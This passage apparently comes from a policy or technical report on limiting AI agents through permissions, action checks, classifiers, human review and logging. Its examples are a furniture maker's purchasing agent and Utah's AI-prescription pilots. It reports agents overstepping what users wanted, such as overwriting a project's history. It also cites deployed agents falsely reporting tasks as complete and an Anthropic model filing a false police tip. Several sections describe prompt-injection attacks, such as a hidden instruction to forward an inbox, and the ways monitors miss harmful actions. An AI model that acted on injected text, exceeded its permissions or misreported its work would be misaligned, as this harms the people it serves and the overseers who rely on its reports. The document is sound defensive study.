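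Without the daily cap, the €500 limit gives little protection, because the agent can split a large payment. Suppose a dishonest supplier whose account is already on file sends a false bill for €48,000. The agent could pay it in 96 instalments of €500, taking just over an hour and a half at one instalment a minute. With the cap, paying the same bill would take ten days, and staff would stop the agent after it had paid €15,000.

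| Limits | Time until someone stops the agent | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| €500 a payment and €5,000 in any 24 hours | 3 days | €15,000 |
| The same, but the daily cap resets at midnight | 3 days, from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday | €20,000, because the fault touches four calendar days |
| €500 a payment and €5,000 in any 24 hours | 30 days | €150,000 |
| €500 a payment, no daily cap, one payment a minute | 3 days | €2.16 million, or whatever the account holds if that is less |

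The calculation holds only if the bank or the payment software, not the model, enforces the limits, and if the agent cannot raise the cap, add payees or reach money another way, such as with a company credit card. If the company runs three such agents, each with its own cap, the worst case is €45,000. The figure also covers only payments. A leaked price list could cost the company more than €15,000, and no payment limit would prevent the leak.

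The three-day figure is the weakest assumption. In a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor, detection and response took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*). SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* cites another survey, in which 32% of organisations could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work.

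Records of actual incidents are less encouraging. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public list of 59 incidents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light. A security control detected only 11 of them. Some companies may have known about their incidents well before the public did, so 70 days probably overstates how long the faults went unnoticed. But the surveys may understate it for the purchasing agent. A false €400 bill from a known supplier is within the agent's scope, so an alarm for out-of-scope actions would not go off. If the fault went unnoticed for 70 days, the company could lose up to €350,000. Three days is realistic only if the company has someone compare payments with deliveries at least that often, including over holidays.

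Tighter limits also interfere with ordinary business. With 400 invoices a month and 21 working days, the agent pays about 19 invoices a day, so the €5,000 daily cap is enough only if the invoices average no more than about €260. If they average €400, the company has to either raise the cap to about €8,000, which raises the worst case to €24,000, or delay some payments.

### Wrong payments inside the limits

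Permissions don't block a wrong payment if it is within the limits. The bank can't distinguish a €450 bill for varnish that never arrived from one for varnish that was delivered. The company can add a rule that the amount must match an order, which stops some false bills, but this depends on accurate order records and doesn't detect watered-down varnish.

The same is true of choices that break no rule. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its permission system's scope any attack that succeeds using only what the task requires, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid options. If the furniture maker's agent also chose suppliers, a glue seller could influence it with text on a web page, and every resulting purchase would be within the agent's permissions. Someone would have to examine the purchases themselves to catch this.

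Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and send e-mail could leak what it reads, though either permission alone is safe enough. AGENTCAP lets a company forbid an agent to hold two such permissions in the same session, and it checks the whole list of rules before use. For a customer service agent with eight permissions, it examined all 28 pairs and found none that combined sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found a mistake that blocked legitimate work. The agent could never delete a customer's record, because the rule on what deletion first required conflicted with a rule on forbidden pairs.

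### How much protection the designs give

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. Several research groups have used it to measure how well a design stops attacks and how well it lets the agent finish its tasks. The current version has 97 ordinary tasks, and 949 test cases that combine a task with an attack hidden in what the agent reads.

Progent checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules and refuses any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text. Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that e-mail. The to-do list asks for a summary of recent e-mails, posted in a chat, so the language model proposes adding permissions to read e-mails and post messages. If a later e-mail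 contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, the language model might wrongly propose permission for that too.

Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new lists mathematically. If A(P) is the set of actions that a list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old one did not. Any wider list needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests only 6% of changes were of this kind, so a person who approved them would not have to answer constantly.

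Shi and colleagues ran their main test without a human reviewer and approved every change automatically, to imitate a careless user. Even so, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the first list and each addition to it, the share fell to zero. On a second test set, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval. Many of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

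Later designs make different compromises. AGENTCAP uses rules that people write in advance for each kind of work. *SPA* (2026) has the agent plan its steps first and can then add strict rules on data flow, which generally stop the agent from using untrusted text in a sensitive action. CaMeL, a 2025 design, had a similar aim. Shi and colleagues say it takes the agent's plan from the user's request alone and completes somewhat fewer tasks as a result.

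| Design and who tested it | Successful attacks, without and with the protection | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Progent with GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent with GPT-4o, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 45.6% → about 5% | 79 of 97 → 66 of 97 |
| AGENTCAP with GPT-4o, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 45.6% → 5.1% | 79 of 97 → 76 of 97 |
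| AGENTCAP with GPT-5.4, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | 33.2% → 0% | 7 fewer of 97 |
| Data-flow rules added to planning, *SPA* | 4 of 949 → 0 of 949 | 53% → 29% |

The two results for Progent differ on how many tasks it prevents an agent from completing. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the lost tasks to Progent's automatically written rules, which often allow only the values that the language model predicted. Their explanation is plausible, although they have an interest in their own design doing better and they used a newer version of the test. Rules that people write in advance suit the purchasing agent, which does the same job every day. A general assistant that gets a new task every hour needs software to write its rules, and its user will have to accept more mistaken refusals.

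Stopping the last few attacks can make an agent much less useful, as the figures for SPA show. Planning had already stopped all but four attacks, and stopping those four left the agent unable to complete almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. That loss might be worth accepting for an agent with access to a hospital's drug orders, but hardly for one that books meeting rooms.

Kodathala used AgentDojo's banking tasks to test the furniture maker's rule, a list of known payees. The list blocked all seven harmful actions that two recent models attempted, but completed tasks fell from 100% to 80% because it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Each setting had only 20 test cases, so the 20-point loss is weak evidence of how many tasks a particular company would lose. At the furniture maker, six of 400 monthly payments go to new accounts, so the list would hold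 up 1.5% of payments.

In most of these tests, the attacker may fail to fool the model, whereas the €15,000 calculation assumes the worst of the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to that assumption because it inserts the attacker's actions directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Of 609 such attacks, 18 succeeded, which is good protection. In four of the 18, however, the rules did not forbid a dangerous combination of permissions, so the protection depends on people writing complete rules. A determined attacker would look for gaps in them, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have yet to test AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

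### NIST's work on agent identity

Companies don't yet have a finished common standard to follow for agents. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to adapt existing standards. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list five areas of interest: identifying agents, authorising them, delegating a user's access, logging what agents do, and tracking where their data came from.

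Much of the technology exists already. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets a user give a program a limited token instead of a password, and SPIFFE gives each program an identity that other software can verify. These correspond to the credential and the identity in the furniture maker's steps. It is harder to decide what to put in the token. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and what should happen when an agent combines pieces of data into something more sensitive than any one of them. The first question doesn't arise for the purchasing agent, because its job hardly changes, but it does for a research assistant or a programming agent.

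The project begins with agents that companies run on their own systems. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so it won't soon settle the banks' dispute over customers' agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has since published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as soliciting comments and lists a draft project description among the next steps. ("SI", for Super Intelligence, again means AI.) The centre plans to produce a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

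### What organisations do in practice

Companies are giving AI agents more authority. In October, Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems. One newly automated decision would be enough for a respondent to answer yes, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that these organisations have given up human approval altogether.

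Illumio, which sponsored the survey, sells products that restrict connections inside a company's network, so it benefits if readers conclude they need tighter limits. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, also reports that 24% of respondents said AI had reached data it should not have, and 24% said it had taken or triggered an unauthorised action. These figures are self-reported, and an organisation that can't audit its agents may not know about such incidents.

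Although 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, only 25% named an explicit list of permitted actions among their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at Illumio, told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful one. He said organisations therefore plan to add limits once they understand the agent better, but rarely reach that point.

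Other surveys had similar results, though most also come from companies or associations with an interest in security. Cequence, another vendor, found with the analyst firm EMA that 94% of organisations trusted that their agents did not have excessive permissions, while 33% enforced this. In March, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. These organisations have not completed the first step, giving the agent its own identity, and can't reliably apply limits meant only for the agent. The furniture maker can at least find its agent's payments on a bank statement, but reading a file leaves no such record unless the company logs it. Without those logs, a company can't tell how long a fault lasted or what it exposed.

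## Checking individual actions before they take effect

Some wrong payments fall within an agent's permissions, so the company has to catch them one at a time. In an action check, a fixed rule, a classifier or a person reviews a particular action after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect.

A fixed rule checks the action against a condition written in advance, such as whether the furniture maker has paid this account before. It produces the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run and is unaffected by a persuasive invoice, but it can use only facts that software can look up. A classifier, often a second language model, can handle questions that are hard to reduce to a condition, such as whether an e-mail reveals a confidential price, but it misses some harmful actions and stops some harmless ones. A person can find out things that aren't in the company's records, for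 instance by phoning the timber supplier, but people are slow and expensive, and their attention wanders.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two common alternatives to having a person approve everything in advance. The agent can act and then show someone the result, or it can work alone until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it stop and ask.

### Choosing a check for each action

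Whether an action can be undone matters most in choosing a check, because reviewing an irreversible action afterwards is of little use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks about an irreversible step it has already taken, the person is only being notified and has no control over it. One task can include both reversible and irreversible steps. In an example from *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a company can restore its code after an agent's mistake, but a message the agent sent stays public.

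Size and novelty also count. Size is the most damage the action could do, in money or in people affected. Novelty is how far the action differs from those the agent has already performed correctly. A thousand correct payments to known suppliers are little evidence about the first payment to a stranger. The furniture maker might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Size | Novelty | Check |
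|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo | None | Routine | A rule allows it |
| Pay €300 to an account on file, matching an order | Usually, through a credit from the supplier | Small | Routine | A rule allows it, and staff review payments later |
| E-mail a supplier about a disputed bill | No | Usually small | Varies | A classifier looks for confidential details, and a person reads what it flags |
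| Pay €9,000 to an account on file | Perhaps | Large | Routine | A person approves it |
| Pay €300 to a new account | Rarely | Small | New | A person phones the supplier |
| Delete the payment records | No | Large | Never part of the job | A rule refuses it |

One bad score can be enough to involve a person, as with the €9,000 payment to an account on file. The company can also change an action's score by keeping the action reversible for longer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins, which do this. If the agent's e-mails wait in an outbox for an hour, staff can still stop one during that time.

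As with permissions, software outside the agent should pick out the actions that need review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which people list these actions in advance and the surrounding software enforces the list. The agent can also request a review when its instructions are unclear. Such requests are useful extra warnings, but a company should not depend on an agent to report its own mistakes.

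Spain's data protection authority uses a simpler test, according to Nannini and colleagues. An agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people unless a human oversees it. A purchasing agent that reads strangers' e-mails, handles suppliers' personal data and pays bills does all three, so under this test it needs human oversight. The test doesn't specify which of the agent's 400 monthly payments a person should check.

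### What a day of reviews costs

Suppose a larger company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one. Reviewing everything would take

10,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours a day

which is full-time work for more than ten people.

Now suppose a classifier screens every action first. It catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it sends a person 8 harmful actions and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewing these 58 takes 29 minutes. The person never sees the two harmful actions that the classifier misses.

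This trade-off is good if the two missed actions are a clumsy e-mail and a duplicate order. If either could be a €48,000 transfer, the company should add a rule that sends all large payments to a person, however the classifier labels them. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the reviewer recognises all eight harmful actions among the 58.

### How people treat approval prompts

The problem is older than AI agents. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing, but 70% of warnings about a website's encryption. Firefox users clicked through only a third of the encryption warnings. People evidently heed some warnings, and the difference between the browsers suggests that a warning's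 design affects how many they heed.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also turned permission checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions began without them.

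A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the actions, because only 10 in 10,000 are harmful. To measure how attentive reviewers are, someone has to plant harmful actions and count how many they stop.

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

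The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own systems may do better. But the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain that way, since the testers had equally little to lose throughout the session. Anthropic also sells the classifier and benefits if customers trust it.

With the testers' catch rate, the daily figures look very different. If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *c* the share the classifier flags and *r* the share of those the reviewer rejects, the number that take effect is

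*H* × (1 − *c* × *r*)

| Arrangement | Reviewing time a day | Harmful actions that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything and catches every harmful action | 83 hours | 0 |
| A person reviews everything and catches 13.6% | 83 hours | 8.6 |
| The classifier flags actions for a person who catches every harmful one | 29 minutes | 2 |
| The classifier flags actions for a person who catches 13.6% | 29 minutes | 8.9 |
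| The classifier blocks whatever it flags | None | 2, and about 50 harmless actions fail |

An inattentive reviewer is worse than having no reviewer if the alternative is to block every flagged action. The reviewer is there to approve the 50 harmless flagged actions, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything also lets through most of the eight harmful ones.

The figure of 8.9 is probably too pessimistic, because the testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, whereas about one in seven of the flagged actions is harmful. Reviewers who regularly find real problems have more reason to keep looking. A company can check whether its reviewers are still looking by planting a few test forgeries among the flagged payments each month.

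The content of a prompt matters too. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the user may have an opinion about that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that someone who sees only "allow this action?" can't tell what authority they are lending. For the timber invoice, a useful prompt would show the old and new account numbers and that the new one came from an e-mail. It should also give the supplier's phone number from the company's own records, since the forger may have put a false one on the invoice.

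### Letting a classifier decide

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions. It combines all three kinds of check:

1. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. Users can add narrow rules of their own.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review and reverse them.
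3. A classifier judges everything else. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. This prevents a plausible excuse or an instruction hidden in a web page from influencing it directly, but it also deprives the classifier of context. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

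Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had gone too far. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

In the example of 10,000 daily actions, the first stage alone would send a person about 858 actions, or seven hours' work. Adding the second stage would cut this to 48 actions, or 24 minutes' work, but let through one more harmful action a day. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

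In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Better detection of dangerous commands would not prevent these misses. Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier is designed never to approve. To take one of these actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

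Later results are better, though most come from Anthropic. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and improvements cut the share it missed from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

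Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure from an outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases. Many of these actions never reached the classifier because they were file changes of the kind that the second step allows. The account is secondhand and the test was built to be difficult, so 81% is not an estimate of everyday performance. The test does show that even a good classifier cannot catch a dangerous action if the earlier sorting never sends it to the classifier.

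The error rates differ mainly because the tests differ. A command that is clearly dangerous is easier to recognise than one that is dangerous only if the user meant something else. A company should therefore measure a classifier on its own agents' actions before relying on a reported error rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

### Utah's graded approval of AI prescriptions

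A company or regulator may also want to begin with strict checks and relax them as evidence accumulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this for agents, which must demonstrate their reliability before the checks are relaxed.

Utah is trying it in medicine. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

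| Patients | What the physician does | What the check can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | The harm to that patient |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further harm, if the review is quick enough to reach the patient |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Repeats of an error that shows up in the sample |

The short list is a fixed rule that makes the later stages easier to defend. Even a badly wrong choice must be a drug on the list, and a patient can stop using a cream.

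Reaching the hundredth patient is not in itself a reason to stop approving prescriptions in advance, because the first stage can reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If there are no serious errors in 100 patients, the rule of thumb used earlier for forged invoices means we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 100 was affected.

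Before the first loosening, the physicians' corrections should be few and minor, and the remaining errors should be ones that a later review could fix. The physicians should also be examining the prescriptions they approve, because the experience with Claude Code suggests that someone who approves a long series of reasonable proposals may stop examining them. To test this, the company could have physicians choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, and could include a few deliberately wrong prescriptions among those they review.

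The second loosening requires evidence about what happened to patients, since a physician rereading the same questionnaire may repeat the AI's mistake. Five hundred patients without a serious error would put the rate below about 0.6%. The sample must also be large enough for the number of prescriptions. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 a week, a physician checks 50 at random, and a software update makes 1% of prescriptions unsuitable. Each weekly sample has about a 40% chance of including an unsuitable prescription, so the physician would take two and a half weeks on average to find the fault, and about 25 patients would be affected. Checking more of the unusual patients would probably reveal it sooner. The pilot should also return to an earlier stage when the AI is replaced with a new version.

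The evidence from an older Utah pilot is ambiguous. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians are to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. These stages are longer than Nolla's, although the AI only continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen. The difference is defensible because a mistake with a diabetes drug can do more damage than one with an acne cream, but starting a treatment is a more novel decision than renewing one.

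Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious the disagreements were in the other 9%. The state might relax the checks if the physicians would only have asked for a blood test sooner, but a few dangerous renewals would be a reason to stop. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state has begun an independent review. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board had strongly recommended suspending the pilot.

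The state's contract with Nolla gives the company reasons to be careful at every stage. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch. Any change to the safety protocol needs the written consent of all parties, so Nolla can't shorten a stage on its own. Nolla also may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs, so it remains exposed to claims from patients whose prescriptions no physician looked at.

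### Human oversight under Article 14

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, though this requirement does not yet apply. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

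Nannini and colleagues read the Article as requiring a person to approve an action in advance only where the provider's risk assessment shows that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. If an action is irreversible and could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, review afterwards may not be enough. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

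Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and sends the rejection letters. A recruiter who only clicks "I agree" when the agent starts work cannot intervene later, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* concludes that such a consent screen does not satisfy Article 14. The recruiter need not read every letter, because the agent could send the clear rejections and hold those near the cut-off, where a small error in the score would change the result, for the recruiter to review. Nannini and colleagues suggest the same for credit scores. The recruiter would still need to check a sample of the clear cases, because a biased score can be far from the cut-off.

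The duty leaves gaps in what the model's developer and the employer must do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the provider, which builds the recruitment agent, must explain the agent's limits and help users detect failures. It needs detailed information about the underlying model to do this, but the Act does not require the model's developer to disclose enough. The employer, as the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee the agent and follow the provider's instructions, but it is not clearly bound to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

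The provider can fill part of the first gap by testing its own agent, and it can make the software hold borderline rejections without inside knowledge of the model. But it can't easily warn recruiters about rare failures that only the developer has seen. The second gap seems more serious, because an employer could buy a well-designed agent and still give a single recruiter 5,000 decisions a day to oversee. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and this recruiter would reduce either very little.

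### Holding only the steps that depend on a disputed action

Holding an action for review can stop a whole job, which pressures the reviewer to approve it quickly and managers to reduce the number of checks. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software work out which later steps need the result of the held action and suspend only those.

Suppose the purchasing agent has four jobs on Friday afternoon: pay the timber invoice, pay a varnish bill, book a van to collect the timber once the supplier has its money, and send the finance director the week's total. The timber invoice lists a new account, so the software holds that payment. The varnish payment can go ahead. The van and the weekly total must wait, because both depend on whether the company pays for the timber. If an employee reaches the supplier on Monday and approves the payment, the software checks the remaining steps again before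 they run, since the van may no longer be available.

The proposal suits agents with long lists of separate jobs, and the furniture maker could probably wait until Monday for its reviewer with little inconvenience. It is weaker where actions are connected in ways the software doesn't record. If the forger also sent the varnish bill, doubts about the first invoice are a reason to hold the varnish payment too, even though neither payment depends on the result of the other. Both payments also draw on the same bank balance. Designers should therefore let the reviewer extend a hold, for example to everything that arrived by e-mail that day.

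### Harm that no single action shows

As with the biased hiring tool, a reviewer can find every action reasonable and still miss a harm spread over many of them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It answers messages, arranges meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Suppose it politely declines every student's request for a meeting in a busy month. Each refusal is reasonable, but by the end of the month no student has met with the group leader.

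Approving each message would defeat the purpose of the agent, and Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing patterns afterwards comes too late for some harms. They propose that before the agent starts, the leader should set rules, priorities and conditions under which it must ask a person, then inspect the results and revise these instructions. A rule that the agent must ask before refusing the same student twice would catch the problem early, but the leader may not think of it until after the first bad month. Running totals, such as refusals per group of correspondents, can reveal a pattern that nobody predicted, if someone checks them often enough.

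A check can also fail because the reviewer lacks context, as with the €450 bill for varnish that never arrived. Reading the invoice and the order more carefully would not help, because only the warehouse staff know whether the varnish arrived. The payment software has to obtain the delivery record and show it beside the invoice, or block the payment if there is no record.

Omissions are harder still, because an action check starts only when the agent proposes an action. If the purchasing agent overlooks an invoice, or never passes on a supplier's warning about contaminated glue, there is nothing to approve or block. The agent's own report may not reveal the omission either. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the systems they had worked on showed otherwise.

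To find omissions, the company needs an independent list of what should have happened. Software can compare the invoices that arrived with those the agent paid, disputed or passed to a person, and alert staff to any still unmatched after five days. This works for invoices because each one leaves a record when it arrives. For the glue warning, someone would have to decide in advance that safety notices need an answer, and set the mail system to send them to a person as well as the agent.

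## Tracing actions to those answerable, and stopping them

If every check misses the forged timber invoice, the furniture maker will probably learn of the loss when the real supplier asks for its money. Staff then have to work out what the agent did, who gave it authority and whom to tell, and prevent a second payment. They can do this only if someone has already set up record-keeping and a way to stop the agent.

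### What a log entry should hold

A useful log entry gives the time, the agent, the person it represented, the permission it used, the action and the result. On the Friday of the false invoice, the log might contain these entries:

| Time | Agent | Acting for | Permission used | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Purchasing agent | Purchasing manager | Read the invoice mailbox | Open message 8812 | Invoice for €48,000, account ending 4471 |
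| 14:02:31 | Purchasing agent | Purchasing manager | Read orders | Look up the timber order | Goods and amount match |
| 14:03:05 | Purchasing agent | Purchasing manager | Pay suppliers | Pay €48,000 to the account ending 4471 | Bank accepts the payment |

Staff start from the last entry, which has the details the bank needs to attempt a recall. They use the agent's name to identify which credential to cancel, and trace the permission to whoever granted it without requiring a hold on new accounts. The first entry shows that the account number came from an e-mail. No entry shows the agent comparing that number with the supplier's records because nobody had given it access to them, so the company's set-up was at least partly to blame.

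Tracing the payment as far as the model's developer also requires logging the model's version and the developer's reference number for each request. The developer can then look up the request in its own records and check whether other customers' agents have been misled by similar wording.

The software that carries out an agent's actions should write the log, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Logs can contain prices and personal data, so an entry can point to an e-mail instead of copying it.

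The company also has to keep the log long enough. In the public list of agent incidents mentioned earlier, the median time before an incident came to light was 70 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs to examine in at least half of those cases. Someone must also search the records properly. The incident that Anthropic missed in its first search dated from January 2026, and the company found it only in August.

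Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, describes a simulated crisis for senior executives whose companies develop or use agents. The fictional company's logs had too little detail to reconstruct what an agent had done. Illumio's survey suggests that many real companies have similar gaps.

### From an agent to a company

The furniture maker's log doesn't help an outsider who receives a strange order from an agent and wants to know who is behind it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose identifiers that distinguish one running copy of an agent from another and can carry further information about it. They treat "identity binding", which links the agent to a person or company, as a separate function. Without that link, the outsider could use an identifier to tell that two orders came from the same agent, but not to find the person or company to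 sue.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes official registers for agents and for the most advanced models. A public register already gives an address for sending legal papers to a company, so someone who wants to sue it doesn't have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield argues that agents which trade for days without supervision will need similar public, lasting and traceable identification. Private registers could cover their own members, but not a stranger whom an agent harms.

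The register of models would be confidential. Developers would tell the government how much computation and data they had used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model had, how they had tested it and what they knew about its abilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. The aim is to let officials see what exists before they decide what to regulate. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to file a disclosure statement with a state office from 2027, but the statement describes the firm and does not identify each agent built on its models.

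Hadfield would have buyers do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker can legally work in the country. Banks and sellers could have the same duty to check agents. Foreign developers would have to register too, or lose their commercial customers.

### Privacy, cost and agents that never register

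The privacy problem is greatest for personal assistants. If an assistant shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a clinic, the three can combine their records and learn a good deal about the assistant's owner. The assistant could show each of them a different number, which only the register's operator could link to the owner, and only under a court order. This would limit such tracking, but the register would become a target for thieves and a temptation for governments. A company's purchasing agent raises less concern, because its suppliers already know who the customer is.

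The number of registrations depends on what counts as one agent. If the furniture maker's software starts a new copy for each invoice, registering every copy would mean 400 registrations a month. The company could instead register the agent once and number the copies in its own log. Hadfield suggests that buyers might have to verify a model's registration every time they use it. Software can do this quickly, but the designer must decide whether to stop every agent or let them all through unchecked when the register is unavailable.

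Criminals will not register honestly. Requiring banks and large marketplaces to check registration could keep unregistered agents out of much of the economy, but an agent working through a person's browser may look like that person. Some services have good reasons to accept messages from strangers. The timber forger could have written the e-mail by hand, and the furniture maker's agent would have passed the bank's check because it was genuine. Hadfield leaves open whether a firm should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for internal use.

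Registration therefore seems most useful for agents that make payments or sign contracts, where the other party already has a reason to check identity. The case for requiring it from every assistant that reads a web page is much weaker.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there. The tip was marked as spam.

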